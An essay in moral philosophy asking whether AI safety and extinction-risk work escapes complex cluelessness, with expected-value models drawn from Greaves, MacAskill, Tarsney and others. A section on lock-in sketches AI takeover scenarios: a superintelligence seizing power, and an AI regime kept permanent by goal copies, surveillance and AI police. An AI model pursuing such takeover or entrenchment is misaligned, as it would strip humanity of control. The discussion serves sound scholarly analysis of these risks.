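# Whether AI safety and existential-risk work escapes complex cluelessness

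## What cluelessness is and what escaping it would require

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is the predicament of someone who wants to do good but cannot tell whether an act does more good than harm once all its consequences are counted, including those centuries or millennia away. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a problem for consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good its consequences are. But it affects almost any moral view, since almost all give consequences some weight. In the last ten years or so it has also become a practical worry within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and rely heavily on measurements of what charities achieve.

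In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) describe a philanthropist, Shivani, who is deciding where to give. Suppose she has been paying for insecticide-treated bed nets in malarial regions, which save a life for around $4,000, and then comes to doubt that anyone knows whether saving those lives makes the long-run future better or worse. A common reply is that she should instead fund AI safety, meaning research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Greaves and MacAskill also think AI safety is the better use of her money, though they admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on its cost-effectiveness. The advice is odd, because she lost confidence in nets when the evidence didn't extend far enough into the future, and AI safety has even less evidence behind it. Its supporters reason that an AI catastrophe would be so lasting and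 so plainly bad that work on AI safety clearly makes the future better, even if nobody can measure by how much. It is far from obvious whether that is right.

### Expected value and existential catastrophe

Nobody can foresee an act's actual consequences in full, so the usual approach ranks acts by expected value: take each possible outcome, multiply its value by its probability given the act, and add up the results. In symbols,

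EV(A) = Σ p(o | A) × V(o),

where A is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes and V is how good each one is.

Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety is a sum of this kind. Nets save one life per $4,000, so $100 of nets saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. That cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and $100 buys a ten-millionth of that cut, or one chance in a trillion. On their most cautious figure for the number of future lives, 100 trillion, this comes to 100 lives per $100. On their main figure, a trillion trillion, it comes to a trillion lives. The comparison deliberately leaves out the long-run effects of nets, which is a major omission for a donor whose whole trouble is those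 effects. Greaves and MacAskill grant that nets might even be the best way of making the far future go well, and say only that they think this unlikely.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains that extinction alone is too narrow a definition because other outcomes could be about as bad, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence, or a totalitarian regime that advanced technology makes permanent. She thinks "potential" is best understood as expected value. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. That value is the amount the world would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. She suggests that a large fraction might be 90%, but that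 50% would be reasonable too. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow therefore counts, although a good future remains possible.

This definition includes a value judgment, so preventing an existential catastrophe is good more or less by definition. But the definition does not settle whether a particular event, such as AI systems taking permanent control of civilization, would be one. Greaves notes that even a takeover in which humans die out need not qualify, if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. She also uses premature extinction as her benchmark for how bad a catastrophe must be to count as existential, though she acknowledges that the badness of extinction is controversial.

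### Simple cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the standard example, in which she pauses on her way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause changes when both women reach each later point on their journeys. That delays or advances other people by a few seconds, and they in turn delay others. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does, along with all its consequences, traces back to the pause. These differences will easily outweigh the good of helping one person cross the road.

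Greaves argues that the effects neither fade over time nor cancel out. The number of people whose identity depends on the pause grows from one generation to the next. Independent random effects also don't cancel completely. If each of n effects adds or subtracts one unit at random, the average size of the total grows with the square root of n, so 10,000 such effects leave a total of about 80 units, on average, in one direction or the other. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping has the better actual consequences.

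Expected value can still justify helping the lady cross. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. If the two stories deserve equal probability, they cancel out when we compare the options' expected values, leaving only the foreseeable good of helping her cross. This is simple cluelessness, in which we don't know an act's distant effects but have no reason to think they favour one option over another, so they cancel in expectation.

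The step to equal probabilities relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence that favours any of them. Unrestricted versions of the principle give contradictory probabilities. For a book drawn from an unseen shelf, the probability of a red cover could be 1/2 (red or not red) or 1/n (one of n colours). Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, since reasoning about coin tosses and medical statistics requires one, even though nobody yet knows how to state it. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

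Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, keeps the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness but defines it differently. Helping the lady does raise the chance of befriending her, or of falling in love with her son, so the probabilities of such consequences are not strictly equal whether or not the agent helps. For Friederich, cluelessness is still simple if the agent has no reason to expect the unforeseeable consequences of either act to be substantially better. He connects this with how easily a small change in circumstances would break the causal chain.

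### Complex cluelessness

Malaria nets are a different matter, according to Greaves, because here there are real reasons on both sides. Her definition of complex cluelessness compares two acts, A1 and A2, and has three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to expect A1 to have much better unforeseeable consequences than A2, as a systematic tendency and not by chance.
2. There are some reasons to think the reverse.
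3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Let A1 be buying nets and A2 not buying them. Saving a child adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and that person will probably have children. But falling child mortality tends to go with falling birth rates, so later generations might be larger or smaller. Knowing which would still not be enough. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) said she did not know how a larger population affects economic growth, the balance of peace and conflict, or the size of existential risks. With thousands of generations perhaps still to come, she expects these effects to far outweigh the 60 years of life, in expected value as well as in fact. She described herself as "thoroughly clueless about even the sign" of them. The sign of an intervention is whether its total effect is positive or negative in expectation.

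The nets affect the population by saving lives, but they also have effects that don't depend on the lives saved. For instance, when foreign charities pay for front-line health care, local people may put less pressure on their own governments to provide it.

Better measurement helps somewhat. The charity evaluator GiveWell counted little besides deaths of children under five in its 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. By 2020 it had added non-fatal illness, stillbirths, and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. The analysis still left out almost all the effects on population over later generations. Indifference reasoning doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few draw on different evidence and so are not symmetrical. No sensible principle requires assigning equal probabilities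 to a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Her three conditions also hold when someone picks a degree course or decides whether to have children, and most people make such choices without paralysis. Perhaps the paralysis over charity is an overreaction, or perhaps the conditions omit whatever makes charity feel different. A sceptic can also insist that a rational person always has definite probabilities. On that view there is no deeper problem, and the donor should settle on her probabilities and act on them.

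### Beliefs without a single number

The donor might just as well have settled on a different number, so Greaves explores imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. If the evidence does not favour one probability function over its rivals, a person with imprecise credences keeps all of them. Philosophers call this set the person's representor.

An option can have a different expected value on each function in the set, so "better" needs a new definition. The natural one is a unanimity rule, on which one option is better than another if and only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. Greaves and MacAskill give this rule without committing themselves to imprecision, and they let the functions differ in values as well as probabilities. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adopts a version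 of this rule and adds that two options are incomparable when neither is better and their expected values are not equal on every function.

An example with invented numbers shows how a verdict can split. Suppose a net saves a child, adding 60 years of life, and its long-run effect is either a gain or a loss of 1,000 years. The donor's set contains two functions.

| | Probability that the long-run effect is a gain | Expected value of the net, compared with doing nothing |
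|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.6 | 60 + 600 − 400 = +260 |
| Function 2 | 0.4 | 60 + 400 − 600 = −140 |

She would buy the net if she used only the first function, and would not if she used only the second. With both, she cannot rank the two options. They are not tied, since any small bonus would break a tie. Even if the net saved two children and the long-run stakes stayed the same, the expected values would be +320 and −80, and the two functions would still give opposite verdicts.

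The larger the long-run stakes, the less the child's 60 years matter. In this example, the net breaks even when the probability of a gain is 0.47. If the stakes rise from 1,000 years of life to a million, the break-even probability rises to 0.49997, and the sign of the net depends almost entirely on whether the donor's probabilities of a gain are above or below one half.

In a split case, a liberal rule permits any act that no alternative beats on every function, so the donor may buy the net or not. A restrictive rule permits only acts that no alternative beats on any function, which rules out both options. Greaves thinks neither rule explains why the situation is uncomfortable, since both acts have the same status under each and the donor could simply pick one. She tentatively leans towards a third rule, on which it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

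### The escape argument

In her 2020 talk, Greaves discussed five responses to cluelessness. One is to make cost-effectiveness analyses more sophisticated, which she said is worth doing, but the analyses would include more effects and still leave others out. Other responses are to give up on effective altruism, to count only the effects a donor can estimate, or to make bold guesses about all effects until the end of time. Greaves worries that if donors rely on bold guesses, one might guess that a larger population is good and another that it is bad, so their donations would cancel out.

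Greaves's fifth response, "probably my favourite one", was to "go longtermist". If the value of nets depends mostly on their effects on the far future, and nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad, a donor might do better with acts whose long-run effects she has at least some clue about. Greaves tentatively suggested lowering the chance of premature extinction and improving long-lasting political institutions. Friederich denies that this gets around complex cluelessness, and the dispute continues. In June 2026, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) restated the sceptical case and invited objections, while *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer to it.

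Applied to extinction or AI, the escape argument needs four premises:

1. The effect lasts. The work changes which of two very long-lived conditions the world settles into (Greaves and MacAskill call these persistent states).
2. The future that the work favours is better than what would replace it.
3. The work moves the risk in the intended direction.
4. The work's other effects do not outweigh this.

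A rough formula shows how they fit together. Let δ be the amount by which the work lowers the probability of the bad outcome, T the length of time for which the difference persists, v₁ and v₀ the value per century of the favoured future and of its replacement, and S the expected value of all the work's other effects. Then, compared with doing nothing,

change in expected value ≈ δ × T × (v₁ − v₀) + S.

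The first premise makes T enormous, the second makes v₁ − v₀ positive and the third makes δ positive. The fourth keeps S from being negative enough to reverse the total. A huge T makes the first term large but does not affect its sign. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figures, $100 that lowers the risk by one in a trillion is as good as saving 100 lives, and $100 that raises it by the same amount is as bad as losing 100. S can be just as large, because a side effect that adds one in a trillion to another extinction risk would cancel the gain.

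For someone with imprecise credences, the total has to be positive on every function in her set. It will be if all four premises hold on every function, though it could also be positive by luck, for example if the work backfired and brought about a future that was in fact better. A total that is positive on every function shows only that the work beats doing nothing. To prefer the work to nets, she needs it to do better than them on every function, including any on which the nets' own long-run effects are vast and good.

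DiGiovanni divides the requirements in two, crediting Anni Leskelä with the framework. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target variable in the intended direction would be good overall. This corresponds to the first two premises, since the second gives the direction and the first explains why the difference is so large. An intervention has implementation robustness if it does move that variable as intended, without effects on other variables that outweigh the benefit. This corresponds to the third and fourth premises together.

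AI safety work could fail on either count. DiGiovanni's example of the first is that it may be unclear whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by AI systems with other goals. As for implementation, safety research might make AI companies complacent and so increase the risk of an AI takeover, or it might make a war between great powers more likely. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to hold that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That claim about implementation needs its own defence, because a donor could be right that an AI takeover would be terrible and still not know whether her grant makes one less likely.

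## Why effects on extinction or lock-in might last

The escape argument requires that a grant to AI safety change the world for a very long time, and most acts don't seem to do that. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this worry as the washing-out hypothesis, the hypothesis that the difference in expected value between two acts shrinks so quickly as one looks further ahead that near-term effects usually decide which act is better. They accept it for some decisions but reject it for how a society should spend its money, because they think a few kinds of work can affect which of several very long-lasting conditions the world ends up in.

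### Actual and expected effects

Actual effects don't wash out. In Greaves's example, pausing to help an old lady across the road affects more people with each generation. But those distant effects cancel in expectation, and the washing-out hypothesis is only about expected differences.

An expected effect can fade in two ways. The world may go back to how it would have been anyway, as when a city rebuilds after a war. Or the effect may last, but nobody can tell whether it is good or bad. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that both are common, and he uses the phrase "washing out" only for the second.

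His evidence that the world tends to revert comes from persistence studies, a field that looks for historical events with lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. A few effects may have lasted much longer. For example, the African slave trade may still depress trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest. But other researchers dispute many of these findings. Most of the events also had enormous short-term effects, so they don't show that an act's distant effects often outweigh its near ones.

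As an example of an effect that lasted but is hard to evaluate, Thorstad gives the Roman sack of Carthage. It changed the course of Western civilization, and it is difficult to say even now whether that was for the better. Researchers have rarely checked forecasts over even 20 or 30 years, with mixed results. Thorstad borrows a small model from Gabaix and Laibson to show why this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an act is as likely to be good as bad, with variance σ_U² in its possible value. She then gets a forecast s, whose error has variance σ_ε². The value she should now expect is

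D × s, where D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε² / σ_U²).

If the error variance is 99 times the original variance, the expected effect should be 1% of the forecast effect. Poor forecasting therefore moves the expected effect towards zero without changing its sign, and 1% of an astronomical effect may still be astronomical. The model also starts from a symmetric distribution, and Thorstad concedes in a footnote that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption under complex cluelessness.

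### Persistent states

Extinction looks like an exception, because nobody would be left to rebuild. Greaves and MacAskill describe such exceptions in general terms. They treat history as a path through the conditions the world could be in at a single moment, each specified in full detail. A persistent state is a set of these conditions that the world, once in it, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If there are at least two such states, one much better than the other, and the world may soon settle into one of them, then an act that changes the probability of ending up in the better one will have effects that don't quickly wash out.

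Their clearest case of a persistent state is the non-existence of humanity, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. They also count humanity's existence as persistent, because mammal species typically last around a million years and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Ten billion lives per century for a million years gives their cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives. Their main figure, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and conscious computers. Unlikely futures with very large populations dominate such estimates. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected total, while a 50% chance of no future at all only halves it.

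With numbers this large, tiny changes in risk matter a great deal. A cut of one millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so it is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶ lives, or 10⁻⁸ × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁶ lives.

The sum gives a future life that would not otherwise exist the same value as a life saved today, and it depends on the assumption that lives are good on average.

On the cautious figure, though, only two of Greaves and MacAskill's four examples beat bed nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracked large asteroids for $71 million, comes out at 0.05. Finding the remaining large asteroids would save only 0.00003 lives per $100, and strengthening health systems against pandemics 0.02. Only AI safety is far ahead, at 100 lives, and it is the example with the least evidence behind it. (These figures are from the 2021 working paper, which became a chapter in an Oxford University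 Press collection in 2025.)

AI could also produce a persistent state without causing extinction. In one scenario Greaves and MacAskill describe, a superintelligent AI takes over the world to pursue its own aims. In the other, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate everyone else, and its leader hands power to an AI with his goals before he dies. Greaves and MacAskill think either regime could last as long as civilization does, and that its value would depend heavily on the ruling AI's goals. Since the future population could be huge either way, this part of their case doesn't depend on whether creating extra happy people is good.

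Preventing a permanent bad state has a lasting effect only if the good state lasts too. Humanity already exists, so preventing extinction keeps the world in its current state. Similarly, preventing an AI takeover this decade leaves humans in charge, but they could still lose control in the next.

### Tarsney's four factors

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, makes this requirement explicit. He considers strategies that try to put the world into some state S when it would otherwise have been in the opposite state, ¬S. Their value depends on four factors:

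- Importance: how much better S is than ¬S at a given time.
- Tractability: how much the work can raise the probability of S.
- Persistence: how long the world will stay in S.
- Complement persistence: how long it would otherwise have stayed in ¬S.

The last of these is easy to forget. If a campaign wins a reform that parliament would have passed ten years later anyway, the campaign adds only ten years of the reform, no matter how secure the new law is.

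In the rough formula for the escape argument, importance is v₁ − v₀, tractability is δ, and the two kinds of persistence together determine T. Suppose the world leaves S at a constant rate a and leaves ¬S at a constant rate b. The expected difference between starting in S and starting in ¬S then fades as e^(−(a + b)t), so it lasts 1/(a + b) on average, which is no longer than the average duration of the less stable state. Extinction may be permanent (b = 0), but preventing it has only a short-lived effect if something else soon wipes out the survivors.

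Tarsney combines the two rates into a single rate, r, of what he calls exogenous nullifying events. A negative event, such as a later catastrophe, puts the world into ¬S whatever state it was in before. A positive event puts it into S, for example if another intelligent species evolves on Earth or an alien civilization arrives. After either kind of event, what the donor did no longer affects which state the world is in.

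### The cubic growth model

To put numbers on this, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in good health). He calls this amount one valon. The other, L, is a grant to reduce existential risk, where S means roughly that an intelligent civilization exists in the part of the universe reachable from Earth. He counts L's benefits only from the year 3022. If civilization spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and

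EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n((t − t_l) × s)] × e^(−rt) dt, with t running from 0 to t_f.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Change in the probability of S in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t | Years after 3022 | – |
| t_f | When the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| v_e | Yearly advantage of S over ¬S on Earth | 6 × 10⁵ valons |
| v_s | Yearly advantage of S per settled star | 3 × 10⁴ valons |
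| t_l | Start of interstellar settlement | 0 |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Varied |

The square bracket gives the advantage of S at time t, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then.

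Tarsney deliberately chooses a low p. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A $1 million grant buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so he sets p at two trillionths of one percentage point (2 × 10⁻¹⁴). Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety works out at 10⁻⁸ per $1 million, which is 500,000 times higher.

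He offers two scenarios for v_s. In "Space Opera", people live on planets much as they do now, with 300 million around the average star. In "Dyson Spheres", structures around each star capture its energy to run simulated minds, equivalent to 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. He puts v_s at 10²⁰ valons in that scenario (the conversion gives 10²¹, but a factor of ten makes little difference here). His main results use Space Opera.

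| r (per year) | Average wait for a nullifying event | Value of the risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.0000012 valons |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.00034 valons |
| 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,400 years | 1 valon |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,200 valons |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47 million valons |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 449 billion valons |

The two grants are equally valuable when r is about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. Just below that rate, dividing r by ten multiplies the value of the risk grant by about ten thousand, because a civilization that lasts ten times as long also reaches a thousand times as many stars.

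The test is much harder to pass without space settlement. Tarsney's steady state model drops the term for other stars, and the break-even rate falls to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or one event in 83 million years. He calls this extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could alone exceed it. But this result depends on his cautious inputs. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as today, the break-even rate rises to 0.006 per year, which he thinks is realistic.

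### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities greatly raises the risk grant's expected value. Suppose a donor is sure that humanity will settle space. She is 99.9% confident that r is 10⁻³ and gives the remaining 0.1% to 10⁻⁶. Her average r is just under 10⁻³, and at that rate the grant would be worth less than a thousandth of a valon. But its expected value is the average of its values at the two rates, weighted by her confidence in each. The grant is worth 47 million valons at 10⁻⁶, so a 0.1% chance of that rate contributes 47,000 valons.

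Tarsney also applies this reasoning with more pessimistic credences. He assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement and, if settlement happens, one in a thousand to r being 10⁻⁶ or lower. The grant's expected value is then still at least 47 valons, nearly all of it from a scenario with a probability of one in a million. If he adds small credences in Dyson spheres and faster travel, the minimum rises to 1.6 × 10¹¹ valons.

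He is uneasy that the case for the grant relies on very small probabilities. On his cautious estimates, it has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference in 3022, and most of its expected value depends on further unlikely assumptions, which could bring the joint probability to 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people doubt that anyone should be guided by probabilities that small, though there is no agreed alternative to expected value that avoids this. The worry is less pressing for someone who thinks that p is around 10⁻⁷ and that space settlement and a low r are each more likely than not.

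### Whether the danger passes

People who work on existential risk often think the present risk is high, which makes the work seem urgent. Thorstad argues that high risk may also make success less valuable. If risk stays high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little in the long run, because another will probably follow. If risk is low, the next catastrophe is hard to identify and prevent.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of extinction is ρ in every century, and a century of survival is worth v. Someone who knows that humanity will get through this century can expect

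v + (1 − ρ)v + (1 − ρ)²v + … = v/ρ.

Lowering this century's risk by δ is therefore worth δv/ρ. If ρ is 20%, v/ρ is five centuries' worth of value, whereas Greaves and MacAskill assume 10,000 in their cautious estimate. Spending $100 on AI safety, which they take to cut the risk by one in a trillion, would then save an expected 0.05 lives instead of 100. Removing this century's risk entirely (δ = ρ) is worth exactly v, whatever ρ is, which at 10 billion lives per century is a huge benefit but not an astronomical one.

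The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", when risk is unusually high but will later fall. Suppose the 20% risk applies to this century and the next four, then drops to 0.01% per century. Surviving this century would be worth about 4,100 centuries of value, and the $100 would save 41 lives. A donor who gives this scenario a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% per century forever, would still expect to save about 0.46 lives, or 18 times the figure for nets.

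Tarsney finds the time-of-perils hypothesis plausible but speculative. Surviving another thousand years would be some evidence that the threats aren't extreme, and spreading to other stars would protect civilization against local disasters. But the disasters that spreading clearly protects against, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, are arguably minor next to engineered pathogens, nuclear war and artificial superintelligence. A hundred years ago, most of the risks that now cause the greatest worry were unimaginable, and later technologies may bring new ones. His model starts in 3022, and the perils could be over by then. The value of preventing a catastrophe this century would still depend on humanity surviving the next nine centuries, but a 20% risk per century would reduce that value only about sevenfold.

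Schwitzgebel (2023) goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that nobody can be justified in believing that any act available today will have more than a negligible positive influence on the world a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that the chances of failure compound over time. For an act to matter in a billion years, a chain of causes has to hold for ten million centuries. If it has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the odds of its surviving are below one in 10^1,000,000. He also considers much more optimistic assumptions, in which humanity has a 1% chance of nearly eliminating extinction risk and locking in good values within 10,000 years, and then only a 1% chance of losing this in each million years. Even if humanity succeeds, the chance of that success lasting a billion years is 0.004%.

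This is a good argument against relying on what happens after a billion years, but the escape argument doesn't depend on that. A 1% chance per million years is an r of about 10⁻⁸, the last row of Tarsney's results. In that row the risk grant is worth 449 billion valons, 99% of which comes from about the first billion years. A 50% chance of failure per century would defeat the escape argument, but only for a donor who was almost certain the chance was that high. Schwitzgebel himself is willing to weigh effects over a thousand years, and thinks AI risk is worth taking seriously on that scale.

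He also argues that if there is any chance that every act has infinitely many good and bad effects, expected values are undefined. We then couldn't use expected value to compare any two acts, including buying nets and doing nothing, so this is no special reason to doubt work on extinction.

### Whether AI could make a regime last

The evidence that AI could make a regime permanent is thinner than the evidence about extinction. Greaves and MacAskill cite an unpublished manuscript by the physicist Jess Riedel. A blog series on why this could be the most important century also linked to informal notes by Riedel. The same blogger's *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Riedel also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence,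 is AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can.

Regimes usually end because a ruler dies and the heirs want something different, or because of a rebellion, a coup or an invasion. A regime ruled by an AI might last because it could avoid all of these. The AI would not age, and it could keep many identical copies of its goals, so that if one changed, it could restore that copy from the others. Greaves and MacAskill add that it could monitor every aspect of society and use AI police and an AI army to prevent rebellions and coups. If the regime already controlled the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals to invade it.

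Even if all of this is technically possible, somebody would still have to build it. A dictator who wanted an AI to keep his goals forever would first have to make it reliably do what he intended, which is the problem AI safety researchers are working on. Schwitzgebel suspects that a system too rigid to change would also handle unforeseen problems badly, which could hasten its end. He also doubts that anyone could bind creative and intelligent descendants to today's values forever.

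History provides only weak evidence for or against these effects lasting. The rebuilt cities Thorstad discusses had human inhabitants who wanted them back, whereas an AI regime might leave nobody able to restore what came before. Greaves and MacAskill cite long-lived institutions such as the King's School in Canterbury, founded in 597, when discussing whether a fund could keep to its mission for centuries. But lock-in requires an institution's aims to survive, and a school can keep its name and buildings while its aims change completely.

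A regime doesn't need to last a billion years for the first premise to hold. If the stakes were like those in Tarsney's example, preventing a regime would beat the health grant even if such regimes lasted only 10,000 years on average. The harder problem is that after one lock-in is avoided, another ruler or AI may impose one fifty years later. Tarsney makes a similar point about reforms to institutions and values, which he thinks are easier to undo than extinction, or easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails. The effects of preventing an AI lock-in could last as long as those of preventing extinction only if the world afterwards became much better at avoiding lock-ins, or settled into a good state that was equally hard to leave.

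### Persistence and the sign of the effect

Tarsney's formula multiplies everything by p, which he assumes is positive. He notes in a footnote that p can be negative, because it is a difference between two probabilities, but says that nobody would consider the grant as a way of bringing about S unless she judged that it made S more likely. He also stipulates that S is the better state in expectation, and leaves harmful side effects aside. These assumptions are reasonable for his purpose, which is to find out whether good effects last, but they are exactly what a clueless donor doubts.

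Suppose her representor contains one probability function on which the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and another on which it lowers the chance by 1 × 10⁻¹⁴, perhaps because the research speeds up a dangerous technology. With Tarsney's other numbers unchanged, the results are as follows:

| r (per year) | Value if p = −1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Value if p = +2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | −0.00017 valons | +0.00034 valons |
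| 10⁻⁴ | −1.7 valons | +3.3 valons |
| 10⁻⁵ | −16,600 valons | +33,200 valons |
| 10⁻⁶ | −24 million valons | +47 million valons |
| 10⁻⁸ | −225 billion valons | +449 billion valons |

In the top row, the risk grant loses less than two QALYs at worst. The health grant's foreseeable benefits are 10,000 QALYs, so the donor can fund health without worrying about whether the risk grant might backfire. When r is 10⁻⁵, the risk grant's effect ranges from a loss of 166 million QALYs to a gain of 332 million. The effect now lasts a hundred times longer, and she knows no more than before about whether it will be good or bad.

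A donor with a single probability for each value of p doesn't have this problem. If she thinks the values are equally likely, her expected p is 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and at an r of 10⁻⁵ the grant is worth about 8,300 valons. But if her probability for the favourable value ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, her expected p ranges from −0.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to +0.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the grant's worth ranges from −1,660 to +13,280 valons. Making every p in her set a thousand times closer to zero wouldn't help either, because the grant's expected value could still be positive or negative, and a slightly lower r would restore the enormous range.

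Washing out would make cluelessness less troubling. Thorstad notes that if the expected long-term effects of most everyday choices are small, people can be clueless about those effects and still be fairly confident about which choice is better overall. Proponents of the escape argument can't rely on this reassurance, because they deliberately focus on the acts whose effects are least likely to fade. These are also the acts for which a mistake about whether the effects are good or bad would be worst.

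Schwitzgebel shows that the arithmetic can easily support the opposite policy. Suppose a nuclear war now has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but if it doesn't, it frightens the survivors into lowering extinction risk from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. Schwitzgebel isn't recommending war, but arguing that people can invent such stories at will and have no good way of judging between them. Some stories may well be much better supported than others, and war may well be an obviously worse bet than safety research. But the evidence for this has to come from what wars and research do to the risk, since a long future makes both stories matter equally.

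The same gap affects S itself. Tarsney notes that a large civilization might last for ages without staying good, because it could drift between good and bad institutions or moral norms. He thinks it would be an improbable coincidence if the good and bad periods balanced closely enough to leave an expected value near zero. But even if he is right, the expected value could be positive or negative.

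## Whether humanity's survival is good in expectation

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on people's lives being good on average. If lives turn out bad on average, the huge future populations in those estimates make survival look terrible. In the rough formula for the escape argument, the assumption is that v₁ > v₀, where v₁ is here the value of a world with people in it and v₀ is the value of the world after they are gone. The simplest version sets v₀ at zero, on the assumption that nothing good or bad would happen after extinction. Wild animals make that doubtful, and AI systems or aliens might too.

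Even if the future will probably be good, a small chance of suffering on an enormous scale can make its expected value negative.

### Extending the present

One way to estimate v₁ is to add up the welfare of everyone alive now and assume the future contains more of the same. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried this and could not tell whether the total was positive or negative. They think human lives are good on balance, since most people in surveys are fairly content and report more positive than negative emotions. But farmed land animals outnumber people by three or four to one, and farmed fish by about thirteen to one. Most farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. For every person there are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and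 spiders, and many of these species produce vast numbers of young that soon die painfully.

The total value of the future depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a civilization like ours that spreads through space and takes animals with it. When they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, happy people dominated the sum and the future came out good. When they used the square root of that number, suffering wild animals dominated and the future came out bad. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule but a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows which rule, if either, is right.

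Concern for animals also gives some reasons to favor survival. People may give up animal farming as substitutes get cheaper and moral concern widens, although meat consumption per person has been growing for more than fifty years. So far, humans have affected wild animals mainly by destroying their habitats, which has reduced their numbers. If most wild animals have bad lives, extinction would let those numbers recover and would also remove the only species that might one day help them. A world without people would then have negative value, which makes survival better relative to extinction.

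### What future people are likely to want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on an argument about preferences. Technology keeps making people better at getting what they want, so the value of the far future should depend largely on what its inhabitants want for others. They might want roughly what we would want after long and careful reflection, the exact opposite, or things that we regard as neutral. Very few of the countless possible preferences are the opposite of ours, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agreement to be much more common than opposition. If so, people will deliberately do much more good than harm.

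Human history gives some support to the view that humanity's survival is good in expectation. Violence, disease and poverty have declined, and people now extend moral concern to more of humanity. Nearly everyone wants their own life to go well, and cooperation usually benefits everyone who takes part. Natural selection might eventually favour people who only want power. Paul Christiano, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, thinks it would favour patience instead, since altruists who care about the distant future have as much reason as anyone to gather resources and survive. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, is less hopeful because humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

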